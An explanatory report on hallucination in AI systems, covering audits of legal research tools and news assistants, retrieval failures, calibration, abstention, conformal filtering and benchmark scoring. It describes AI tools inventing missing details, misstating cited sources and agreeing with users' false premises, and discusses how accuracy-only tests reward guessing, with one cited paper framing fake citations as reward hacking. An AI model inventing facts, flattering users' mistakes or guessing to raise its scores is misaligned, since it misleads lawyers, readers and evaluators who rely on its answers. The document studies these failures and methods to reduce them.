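Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated about as rarely as Lexis+ AI, but mainly because it answered so few questions fully. It searches only articles by Thomson Reuters' own lawyers, not court decisions or statutes.

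Westlaw's tool wrote the longest answers, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, and a longer answer has more chances to contain an error. If every word carried the same risk of error, answers as long as Westlaw's would raise Lexis+ AI's rate in the last column from 21% to about 31%, so length accounts for only part of the gap between the two tools.

Thomson Reuters objected to an early version of the study, which had not tested Westlaw's tool. According to LawNext's *Stanford will augment its study finding that AI legal research tools hallucinate* (2024), the company said that Ask Practical Law AI was not meant for researching primary law and that Westlaw's tool was the right one for that. The researchers then tested Westlaw's tool, which hallucinated more often than Ask Practical Law AI.

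The questions were deliberately difficult, so these rates do not estimate how often lawyers would meet an error in ordinary use. They also describe products from 2024. The causes of the errors are more likely to have lasted. Magesh and colleagues compared each hallucinated answer with the documents that the tool had retrieved, and often found more than one cause:

| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI |
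|---|---|---|---|
| The search missed the most relevant sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| The source did not apply, or a court had overruled it | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| The model made a reasoning error | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| The model agreed with the user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

Multiplying these shares by the hallucination rates shows that the two larger tools had similar trouble finding documents, but Westlaw's made far more mistakes with the ones it found. Poor searches contributed to a hallucination on about 8% of all questions for Lexis+ AI and 7% for Westlaw. Reasoning errors contributed to one on about 5% for Lexis+ AI and 20% for Westlaw.

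### When the search misses the right document

Searches usually look for text that resembles the question, which may not be the text that answers it. When Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal law, it relied on a source that defined "moral turpitude", an unrelated term. Given a bar exam question about an airline's motion to dismiss a lawsuit over a plane crash, Ask Practical Law AI retrieved material on motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases. The question was really about negligence, so finding the right source required some of the legal reasoning that the source was supposed to support.

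The search method can make a large difference even when the model stays the same. In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) combined four models with two search methods: BM25, which matches words, and E5, which uses embeddings. They used 317 questions with expert-checked answers, covering the GDPR (the EU's data protection law) and a French-language civil code. The table shows the share of answers with at least one claim that the evidence did not support.

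| Model | GDPR, BM25 | GDPR, E5 | Civil code, BM25 | Civil code, E5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20% | 36% | 8% | 22% |
| GPT-4 | 31% | 20% | 16% | 10% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 20% | 22% | 41% | 14% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30% | 48% | 46% | 32% |

GPT-5 did better with BM25 on both sets of laws, but GPT-4 did better with E5. An operator who chooses the better search method and the better model separately therefore can't assume they will work well together.

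With BM25 retrieval, only 1.5% of GPT-5's claims about the GDPR lacked support. But its answers averaged 18 claims each, and one answer in five contained at least one unsupported claim.

If the documents do not contain the answer, the model should report that. LLRX describes tests by Anna Guo in which AI tools had to extract information from legal documents. When a detail was missing, such as a redacted limit on liability, the tools made one up. A verification step could catch the invented limit because the document would not support it, but the step could not supply the real one.

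### When the model misreads or ignores the document

A model can have the right document and still report the opposite of its contents. In Magesh and colleagues' test, Westlaw's tool answered that collateral returned to a lender counts as a return of part of the loan money, citing the Supreme Court's decision in *Robers v. United States*, which held the opposite. In another answer, the tool attributed a position on players' intellectual property in the online game *Second Life* to a court that was only describing the defendant's announcement.

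They also asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. It cited a real case decided by another judge. A filter that only checked whether the cited case existed would pass this answer, and LexisNexis could call it "hallucination-free" in the narrow sense that the link led to a real document. A filter that compared these answers with the cited decisions could catch all three errors without a new search.

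A model can also follow a user's false assumption instead of the retrieved evidence. Magesh and colleagues found that the tools were most accurate on false-premise questions and often corrected the mistake. But Das and colleagues found high hallucination rates on false-premise questions when they tested their systems on 142 new questions written by legal experts. Magesh and colleagues had only 22 false-premise questions and tested different systems, so the difference does not show that models have become worse at correcting users.

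Mismatches between claims and sources are common in news answers too. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC worked with public broadcasters in 18 countries. In late May and early June 2025, 22 broadcasters put 30 shared questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and asked the assistants to use the broadcasters' material where possible. Journalists at the broadcasters then graded 2,709 answers.

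Significant problems of some kind affected 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31%, and included citing a source that did not support the claim and giving no source at all. Significant accuracy problems affected 20% of answers, and 14% lacked important context. Because the 45% includes problems with sourcing and context, it is not the rate of false answers.

Gemini accounts for much of the sourcing problem:

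| Assistant | Any significant problem | Significant sourcing problem |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

Without Gemini, the average for sourcing falls from 31% to 18%. Asking for one broadcaster's material may also have made sourcing harder than for an ordinary question. And the broadcasters had an interest in the result because they want more control over how AI companies use their work.

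The BBC had run a similar test earlier, and on its own questions the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% to 37%. The assistants also refused fewer questions, so the improvement did not come from answering less. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the 45% figure in July 2026, although that figure describes products from a year earlier.

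More recent audits have found problems that checking individual claims would miss. *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) reports that chatbots can get the facts right but handle context and judgement badly enough to lend credibility to conspiracy theories. Sources could support every sentence in such an answer.

### When the source is wrong, out of date or planted

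In an answer that Magesh and colleagues examined, Lexis+ AI gave the "undue burden" test from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* as current abortion law and linked to a later case that described the test. The later case was real and had not been overturned, but the Supreme Court had overruled *Casey* in 2022. A grounding check against the linked case would probably pass the answer.

Magesh and colleagues count an answer as grounded only if its source is also valid law for the question. To apply that standard, a filter would need data on which decisions later courts had overruled. Westlaw has such data, but its tool sometimes repeated a proposition from an overruled case without citing the case, perhaps because the software hid citations that carried a warning. A filter that checked only claims with citations would then skip some of the claims most likely to be false.

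A search can find an accurate page that has the wrong date or covers the wrong place, and news goes out of date faster than law. The broadcasters' journalists found significant problems, not counting sourcing, in 47% of answers about how many people had died in the Myanmar earthquake, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries are hosting the 2026 World Cup. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, found a similar weakness when leading chatbots were asked the same questions every day for ten weeks. Staff graded answers to 22 questions and found that chatbots sometimes presented old information as current and gave rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere.

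Some sources were never meant to be accurate. When Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, the answer relied on a satirical radio segment and presented its jokes as fact, according to the EBU and BBC. A filter that compared the answer with the segment would have found support for much of it.

Some people publish false material hoping that an AI system will retrieve it, as Thomas Germain did with his invented hot-dog championship. Using a bad source can be worse than using no source, as it was for GPT-4o on MedFabric's medical answers.

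NewsGuard, which catalogues false claims, found in its audits that chatbots with web search repeated more of the tested claims in 2025 than a year before. Search gives a model access to corrections, but also to pages that spread the claims.

A 2026 test by NPR, the American public radio network, had a better result. Working with NewsGuard, NPR wrote 30 questions based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia, and put them to six chatbots and four search engines. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* that every chatbot caught the falsehood. Huo (2026) reports in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* that the chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than the search engines, but that the AI summaries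 above search results did worse.

This test covered only foreign propaganda, unlike the 2025 audit, so it does not prove that chatbots have improved. It also used claims that people had already identified as false, for which corrections were probably online. When a model has just invented a claim, no fact-checker will have written about it, so the filter has to find evidence published for another reason.

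### When the checker treats "unsupported" as "false"

As with citations, a search that finds nothing does not show that a claim is false. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this matters. One of its researchers also worked on the 2024 legal test, but this study tested a different task, surveying the laws of all 50 American states. Its 1,647 yes-or-no questions covered unemployment insurance, and the answer key was an official survey by lawyers at the US Department of Labor.

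| Tool | Correct answers | Share of existing laws found | Share of reported laws that exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Westlaw AI | 58% | 91% | 50% |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 29% | 69% |
| STARA | 83% | 87% | 76% |
| STARA, after correcting the key | 92% | 89% | 94% |

Some of the same researchers helped build STARA, a research tool that works through each state's code and tracks definitions and cross-references.

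Lexis+ AI listed the states where it found a given law, and the test counted any other state as "no". Because it missed 71% of the laws, many of those "no" answers were wrong. For example, it left out Alabama when asked which states can deduct overpaid food stamps from unemployment benefits, although an Alabama statute allows this. Westlaw instead reported many laws that did not exist, sometimes by citing unrelated sections.

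The official survey also had gaps. It listed ten states with programmes, or laws authorizing them, that help unemployed people start businesses. STARA found nine of these and five more, and the researchers confirmed all five. Correcting such omissions raised STARA's score from 83% to 92%, so about half of its apparent errors were errors in the survey. The researchers did not make the same corrections for the two commercial tools, so their real scores may also differ from those in the table. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026), a paper on legal citations, describes the general problem that the coverage of the reference determines the hallucination rate a test reports.

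An operator has to decide how to handle claims when the search finds no good evidence either way. Suppose a model makes 10,000 claims, of which 500 are false. The search finds good evidence about 80% of the true claims and 80% of the false ones, and the checker judges that evidence correctly 95% of the time.

| | Pass unsettled claims | Block unsettled claims |
|---|---|---|
| False claims caught, out of 500 | 380 | 480 |
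| True claims blocked, out of 9,500 | 380 | 2,280 |
| Precision | 50% | 17% |
| Remaining error rate | 1.3% | 0.3% |

Blocking unsettled claims catches 100 more false ones but removes 1,900 more true ones. The trade-off would be better if false claims were less likely than true ones to have evidence, which is plausible for invented events. It would be worse for obscure subjects, where even true claims have little evidence. A filter can avoid some of this trade-off by labeling unsettled claims instead of blocking them, as long as readers do not take the label to mean "false".

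### How much error retrieval removes

In the 2024 legal test, GPT-4 without retrieval hallucinated on 43% of the questions, according to LLRX, while Westlaw's tool, which appears to have used GPT-4, hallucinated on 33%. By this rough comparison, retrieval removed about a quarter of the hallucinations. Lexis+ AI's rate of 17% was 60% lower than GPT-4's, but LexisNexis published little about how its tool worked, so differences other than retrieval may have contributed.

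Some of Westlaw's improvement came from answering fewer questions. When Magesh and colleagues counted only direct responses, neither of the two Thomson Reuters tools was significantly more reliable than GPT-4. GPT-4 was also instructed not to hedge unless necessary, so it may have answered when it would otherwise have expressed doubt.

*Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026) compared different prompts for the same models on the exam's writing task. Given no examples, o3 got 236 of its 681 references to laws and precedents wrong, or 35%. Every model hallucinated at a lower rate with prompts that apparently added the text of the law than with prompts that didn't. But supplying statutes would not directly fix invented precedents, and models made most of their errors on precedents, getting 67% of those references wrong, compared with 15% for laws.

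Retrieval can also help when people review the output. LLRX describes a randomized trial with 127 law students. Those who used Vincent AI, a legal tool with retrieval, made about as many hallucination errors as students working without AI. Those who used OpenAI's o1-preview without retrieval wrote better analysis but introduced hallucinations. The tools used different models, so retrieval may not explain the whole difference.

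A general-purpose chatbot with web search can do about as well as specialist legal tools. In July 2025 tests by the evaluation company Vals AI, also described by LLRX, ChatGPT with web search answered 80% of legal research questions accurately, compared with 78% to 81% for specialist tools and 69% for lawyers. On surveys covering many states, accuracy fell by 14 percentage points. Even with access to sources, the systems got about one answer in five wrong.

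Errors also continue to reach courts. beSpacific's *"Hallucinations" by West and Lexis AI?* (2026) cites *United States v. Farris*, in which an appeals court found errors in a brief prepared with CoCounsel, a Westlaw AI product. The lawyer appears to have used CoCounsel after August 2025. Access to a professional legal database did not prevent the errors in this case or remove the need to check the brief, though one case does not give an error rate.

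Many of the errors that remain are small parts of otherwise well-sourced answers. When Das and colleagues combined GPT-4 with E5 on the GDPR questions, 30 of 149 answers had unsupported claims, and 27 of those had only one. A filter that can remove a single claim suits these errors better than one that blocks whole answers. Errors surrounded by well-sourced claims are also harder for readers to notice. Magesh and colleagues consider a real citation with a false description potentially more dangerous than an invented case, because a reader has to open the source and understand it to find the mistake.

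## Calibration: answering only when the model is likely to be right

Many questions have no complete record to check against, and a search may find nothing useful. A system can still make fewer errors on these questions through abstention, which means declining to answer when it is likely to be wrong. To do this well, it needs a reliable estimate of how likely each answer is to be right.

### Confidence and accuracy

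A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be right, and the same should hold at every other confidence level. Similarly, if a weather forecaster is calibrated, it should rain on about 30% of the days for which they forecast a 30% chance of rain.

In this invented example, two models each answer 1,000 questions and state their confidence in every answer:

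| Stated confidence | Answers | Right, calibrated model | Right, overconfident model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 400 | 380 (95%) | 300 (75%) |
| 80% | 200 | 160 (80%) | 110 (55%) |
| 60% | 200 | 120 (60%) | 80 (40%) |
| 30% | 200 | 60 (30%) | 30 (15%) |

The calibrated model gets 280 answers wrong, an error rate of 28%. If it abstains whenever its confidence is below 75%, it gives 600 answers, of which 60 are wrong. That lowers the error rate to 10%, but the model also withholds 180 right answers. With a threshold of 90%, the error rate would fall to 5%, but the model would withhold 340 right answers.

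The overconfident model benefits much less. With a threshold of 75%, it also gives 600 answers, but 190 of them (32%) are wrong, although its stated confidence implies an error rate of about 10%. Its calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, is 20 percentage points.

Real models have been far worse calibrated on hard questions. According to Kalai and colleagues, most models in June 2025 had a calibration error above 70% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions. No model had yet answered as many as 30% of them correctly.

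Calibration alone doesn't make abstention useful. Confidence also has to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones, which is what AUROC measures. The first model in the table is right 72% of the time, so it would still be calibrated if it gave every answer a confidence of 72%, but then no threshold could separate its right answers from its wrong ones. Kalai and colleagues give a more extreme case, a model that hallucinates every time but has zero calibration error because it always states 0% confidence.

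Abstention needs no list of falsehoods because the threshold applies to the model's confidence, whatever the answer is. A model that has no information about Adam Kalai's birthday can assign each date a probability of about 0.3% and decline to answer, which avoids every wrong date without requiring any of them to be labeled.

The earlier theorem that calibrated models must hallucinate does not rule this out, because it uses "calibrated" differently, to mean that the text a model generates matches its training text.

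### Semantic entropy

The simplest way to get a confidence estimate is to ask the model for one, but the model may be overconfident. Semantic entropy instead measures how much the meaning of its answers varies when the same question is repeated:

1. The system puts the question to the model several times, with some randomness in how the model picks its words.
2. It groups the answers by meaning. Two answers go in the same group if each entails the other.
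3. It calculates the entropy of the groups,

*H* = −Σ *p*ₖ ln *p*ₖ

where *p*ₖ is the share of the answers in group *k*. If the system has access to the model's probabilities, it can use the total probability of the answers in each group instead.

Suppose a model gives five answers when asked for the capital of Australia: "Canberra", "It's Canberra", "The capital is Canberra", "That would be Canberra" and "Sydney". Each answer is worded differently, so the entropy of the exact texts is ln 5, or 1.61, the highest possible for five answers. Grouped by meaning, four answers agree and one differs. The semantic entropy is −0.8 ln 0.8 − 0.2 ln 0.2, or 0.50, so most of the apparent disagreement was only in the wording.

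The system then abstains when the entropy is above a threshold. An operator who wants a particular error rate has to find the right threshold by testing on labelled answers, because entropy is not a probability of being right. The method also multiplies the compute needed for each question, because the model has to generate several answers.

Samples can agree on a falsehood. If a model gives the same wrong answer 90% of the time, five samples will all match it 59% of the time, and in those cases the measured entropy will be zero. More samples would reveal some of the variation, but the falsehood would still be by far the most common answer.

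The consistency check that Kalai and colleagues ran on 4,326 factual questions is a two-sample version of this idea. As described earlier, between a third and two thirds of the models' wrong answers survived it. The published scores also show how many right answers the check withheld. The figures below are per 100 questions, except for the last column:

| Model | Right before the check | Right after it | Wrong answers removed | Share of remaining answers that are wrong |
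|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 61 | 19 | 13% |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 42 | 30 | 25% |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 36 | 32 | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 34 | 10 | 37% |

For every model, the check removed more wrong answers than right ones. With Gemini it removed about two wrong answers for each right one, and with GPT-5 about four. But agreement between two samples was far from proof that an answer was right. More than a third of Claude's consistent answers were wrong.

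### Conformal filtering

Neither a confidence score nor an entropy tells an operator how many errors will get through. Conformal filtering uses labelled answers to choose a cut-off that comes with a guarantee. The operator first decides how often it is acceptable for an answer to contain an error after filtering. Call this rate α. The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect *n* answers of the kind the filter will meet, split them into claims, give each claim a confidence score, and have people label it true or false.
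2. For each answer, record the highest score that any false claim received, or zero if the answer has no false claims.
3. Sort these *n* numbers from lowest to highest. The cut-off is the number at position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. In each new answer, delete every claim that scores at or below the cut-off.

The guarantee is

P(no false claim remains in the answer) ≥ 1 − α

Suppose α is 10% and there are 99 labelled answers, so the cut-off is the 90th lowest number. To see why the guarantee holds, imagine adding the new answer's number to the list. If the new answer is of the same kind as the others, its number is equally likely to be in any of the 100 positions. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. If it is, it is no higher than the cut-off, and the filter deletes every false claim in the answer.

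The proof does not depend on how good the confidence scores are. If they are poor, the guarantee still holds, but the filter deletes more claims. Suppose 15 of the 99 labelled answers contain a false claim with a score of 0.99. The 90th number is then 0.99, so the filter deletes every claim that scores 0.99 or less, whether true or false. An empty answer counts as a success because it contains no false claims.

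Even with better scores, the filter deletes some true claims. If an answer has true claims scored 0.95 and 0.60 and a false claim scored 0.80, a cut-off of 0.85 removes both the false claim and the true claim scored 0.60.

The labelled answers include false claims, but the filter uses them only to set one number. It never compares a new claim with them, so a claim that nobody has made before poses no special difficulty. The filter can fail on a new kind of question, however, because its guarantee depends on exchangeability, the assumption that the labelled answers and the new one were equally likely to have come in any order. Answers drawn at random from the same stream of questions meet this condition. If the operator labels answers about famous people and users ask about obscure ones, the guarantee no longer applies, and the filter's output would not reveal the problem.

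The guarantee also holds only on average. A filter could leave errors in 2% of answers about common subjects and 50% of answers about rare ones and still meet an overall target of 10%.

### Penalties for wrong answers

An operator also has to decide how confident the model should be before it answers, and that depends on the cost of an error. Suppose a right answer scores 1 point, an abstention scores 0, and a wrong answer costs *L* points. If the model has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score for answering is

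*p* − (1 − *p*)*L*

This is above zero only if *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence *t*, set *L*/(1 + *L*) equal to *t* and solve for *L*:

*L* = *t*/(1 − *t*)

A threshold of 50% therefore requires a penalty of 1 point, 75% requires 3, and 90% requires 9. With a penalty of 3, an answer with 80% confidence has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3, or 0.2, while one with 60% confidence has an expected score of −0.6.

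A test can create the same incentive without negative marks by giving *t* points for abstaining and none for a wrong answer. Answering then earns *p* on average and abstaining earns *t*, so the model should answer only if *p* is higher. Kalai and colleagues used this version because they considered it easier to understand.

### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

Most tests of language models have no penalty for wrong answers, so *L* and *t* are both zero and any chance of being right makes a guess worthwhile. Kalai and colleagues prove that when a test marks answers only as right or wrong and counts "I don't know" as wrong, abstaining is never the best response, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. They argue that this is one reason hallucinations persist. Developers choose training methods and models partly by their test scores, and a method that reduces hallucination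 by making the model abstain usually lowers those scores.

They examined ten influential tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, grades chatbot responses out of 10. Answering "I don't know" might score 3 or 4 because it does not help the user, while a fair response with factual errors could score 5 or 6.

Their clearest evidence comes from comparing two small OpenAI models on the same 4,326 questions. The newer model, GPT-5-mini, abstains much more often than o4-mini. Each model answered the questions twice, first as written and then with an instruction to make its best guess because only right answers would earn credit.

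| Model | Instruction | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | None | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | None | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | Best guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | Best guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

Without the instruction, o4-mini has higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, even though it makes almost four times as many errors. GPT-5-mini has the higher accuracy when both models are given the instruction. For every 100 questions, the instruction led GPT-5-mini to give 5.8 more right answers and 55.9 more wrong ones, so only about 9% of the extra answers were right. Without the instruction, 43% of its answers were right. GPT-5-mini therefore tended to abstain on questions it was less likely to get right, although more than half of the answers it did give were still wrong.

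Kalai and colleagues propose "open rubrics", which state the scoring rule in the question. They want existing tests to adopt them, because a separate hallucination test has little influence if the main scoreboards still reward guessing. When told the rule, four leading models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, with one exception. Stating a penalty of 1 point also raised the models' scores under that penalty, without a consistency check. Grok 4's average rose from 0.02 to 0.22 points per question, and GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.18.

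The models were still overconfident. Without the consistency check, all four scored below zero with penalties of 3 and 9 points, so they would have done better by never answering.

Open rubrics also changed how the consistency check affected scores. Under ordinary accuracy grading, the check lowered all four models' scores. When the question stated that errors carried no penalty, a different version of the check picked the better of the two answers instead of abstaining, and every model's accuracy rose slightly. When the question stated a penalty, the check abstained and again raised every score. The gain at zero penalty depends on switching to a version that does not abstain, but open rubrics are meant to let a system adjust to the stated penalty.

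These experiments show that accuracy scores can penalize a safer system, but they do not measure how much hallucination results from that incentive and how much from missing knowledge. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out this gap, though it presents itself as a complement to the argument, not a correction. It compares questions about obscure but real things with questions that have no answer. A model has about as little to draw on in both cases, but the honest response differs.

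The incentive to guess also varies with the type of test. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) agrees that popular benchmarks give abstention no reward, but it finds the argument more convincing for multiple-choice questions, where a random guess has a good chance of being right. With four options, 1,000 blind guesses would earn about 250 points, while 1,000 blind guesses at birthdays would earn about three, which gives developers little reason to prefer a model that makes up birthdays. The reward for guessing is much larger when the model has partly learned the answer.

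Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge the limitation that users rarely state how confident they want a model to be. A model could learn to abstain when a test announces a penalty and still guess in ordinary conversation. GPT-5-mini abstained on most questions without being told to, so good default behaviour is possible, but an open-rubric test would not measure it.

### AA-Omniscience

Some tests penalize wrong answers. AA-Omniscience, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, gives 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention, so answering raises a model's expected score only when the answer is more than 50% likely to be right. When the test launched in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), and the best net scores were only slightly above zero.

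Models have improved greatly since then. Artificial Analysis' current results page, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, lists Claude Fable 5.2 with the highest net score, 67, and the highest accuracy, 79%. The lowest hallucination rates are 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, and 8% for LFM3-1.7B, a very small model. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the current version has 3,000 questions, which models answer without search or other tools. It leaves out questions that had become too easy, so its scores are not comparable with earlier ones.

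The "hallucination rate" here is not the share of questions or answers that are wrong. It is

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + abstentions)

The denominator is every question the model did not get right, so the rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it lacks the right one. Even the most accurate model can have a high rate if it guesses on most of the few questions it can't answer.

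The number of wrong answers per 100 questions is the hallucination rate times the number of questions not answered correctly. Per 100 questions, Fable 5.2 gave 79 right answers and had a net score (right answers minus wrong ones) of 67, so it gave about 12 wrong answers. Its hallucination rate is therefore about 57%, or 12 of the 21 questions it didn't answer correctly. Gemini 4 Argon's rate of 4% means that it gave at most 4 wrong answers per 100 questions, whatever its accuracy.

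Results from the older version in September 2026 allow a fuller comparison. The figures for Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra are from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), and those for Claude Fable 5.1 are from an announcement by Artificial Analysis (2026). The last three columns are calculated from these figures.

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong per 100 questions | Score if errors cost 1 | Score if errors cost 3 |
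|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 50% | 15% | 7.5 | 43 | 28 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 51% | 18.9 | 44 | 6 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67.2% | 72.6% | 23.8 | 43 | −4 |

The three models are almost level when an error loses as many points as a right answer earns. Fable 5.1 is clearly ahead when errors carry no penalty, and Argon is clearly ahead when the penalty is 3 points. Argon is cautious, but it gave 13 fewer right answers per 100 questions than Astra. It may not have learned some of those facts and may have withheld right answers in other cases, but these scores do not separate the two.

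A low hallucination rate does not require much knowledge, as LFM3-1.7B's 8% suggests. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a question in Māori. A small model that has learned no Māori can reply "I don't know", whereas a model that has learned some has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right.

Artificial Analysis's main scoreboard now gives models some credit for abstaining, which is close to what Kalai and colleagues asked for. In the version that Artificial Analysis (2026) announced in October, accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of a model's overall score, and 100% minus its hallucination rate makes up another 5%.

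Using the rate this way can lower a model's overall score when it gives an extra right answer. Suppose Fable 5.2 answered one more question per 100 correctly instead of abstaining. Its accuracy would rise from 79% to 80%, adding 0.10 points to the overall score. But its 12 wrong answers would now be out of the 20 questions it didn't answer correctly, instead of 21, so its hallucination rate would rise from 57% to 60% and subtract about 0.14 points. By contrast, an extra right answer always raises the net score.

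### Training for calibration

Developers can also build penalties into training. In ordinary reinforcement learning on questions with known answers, a right answer earns a reward and anything else earns none, so training encourages guessing for the same reason that accuracy tests do. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) describes a method called RLCR, in which the model gives both an answer and a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. Its reward is

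*c* − (*q* − *c*)²

where *c* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared part is the Brier score, a standard measure of how far a forecast was from what happened.

A model earns the highest expected reward by stating its actual chance of being right. If it states confidence *q* in an answer that has probability *p* of being right, the expected reward is *p* − *p*(1 − *q*)² − (1 − *p*)*q*². The slope with respect to *q* is 2(*p* − *q*), so the reward peaks when *q* equals *p*. For example, a model with a 70% chance of being right earns 0.49 on average by stating 70%, 0.45 by stating 50% and 0.40 by stating 100%.

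The reward at that peak is *p*², so the model also gains by finding answers that are more likely to be right. This depends on the *c* at the start of the formula, because with the Brier score alone, a model could get a perfect result by giving an obviously wrong answer with 0% confidence, like the always-wrong model described earlier.

*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives this reward from the penalties for wrong answers by averaging over every possible threshold. If the scores at each threshold *t* are multiplied by 1 − *t*, a right answer earns 1 − *t* and a wrong one loses *t*. A model that answers at every threshold below its confidence *q* then averages *q* − *q*²/2 when it is right and −*q*²/2 when it is wrong, which is half of what the RLCR formula gives in each case. Training with that formula therefore prepares a model for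 users of every level of caution, instead of fixing one threshold in advance.

In the experiments, RLCR substantially improved calibration and kept accuracy high on both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of question. It also did better than classifiers trained to assign a confidence score after the model had answered. This is encouraging for novel false claims because the models appear to have learned something about their own reliability that carried over to new subjects. However, their confidence may still be inaccurate on unfamiliar questions, so an operator would still need to test it on the questions users ask.

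A simpler approach is to reward "I don't know" directly. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that a moderate reward could significantly reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. The size of the reward controlled this trade-off. *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (2025) samples several answers from the model, groups them by meaning, and bases the training reward on how well they agree.

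### Confident errors and unfamiliar questions

Calibration does not remove confident errors. If a calibrated model gives 1,000 answers with 95% confidence, 50 of them are wrong, and a 90% threshold lets all 50 through. Raising the threshold above 95% would block those errors, but it would also withhold the 950 correct answers.

Some of the 50 may be falsehoods that the model learned from its training data. Training with a calibration reward could lower the model's confidence in them if the training questions exposed this kind of mistake. The model would probably stay confident in a falsehood that the training questions did not cover.

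Calibration can also fail without any change in the model if users start asking different questions. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers with 90% confidence. Of these, 900 are about general knowledge, and 95% of them are right. The other 100 are about obscure points of law, and only 45% of them are right. In total, 900 of the 1,000 answers are right, so the model appears perfectly calibrated. But if a law firm used it only for obscure points of law, 55% of the answers given with 90% confidence would be wrong.

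This is most likely to happen with rare subjects. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), citing earlier research, reports that miscalibration is particularly severe on unusual questions and on inputs unlike the training data. An operator can guard against it by testing calibration separately for each subject and setting a higher threshold where the model is overconfident. This requires labelled answers from each subject, but far fewer than it would take to list the subject's possible falsehoods. In the law firm's case, a few hundred checked answers would be enough to show that the model was right only about 45% of the time when its stated confidence was 90%.
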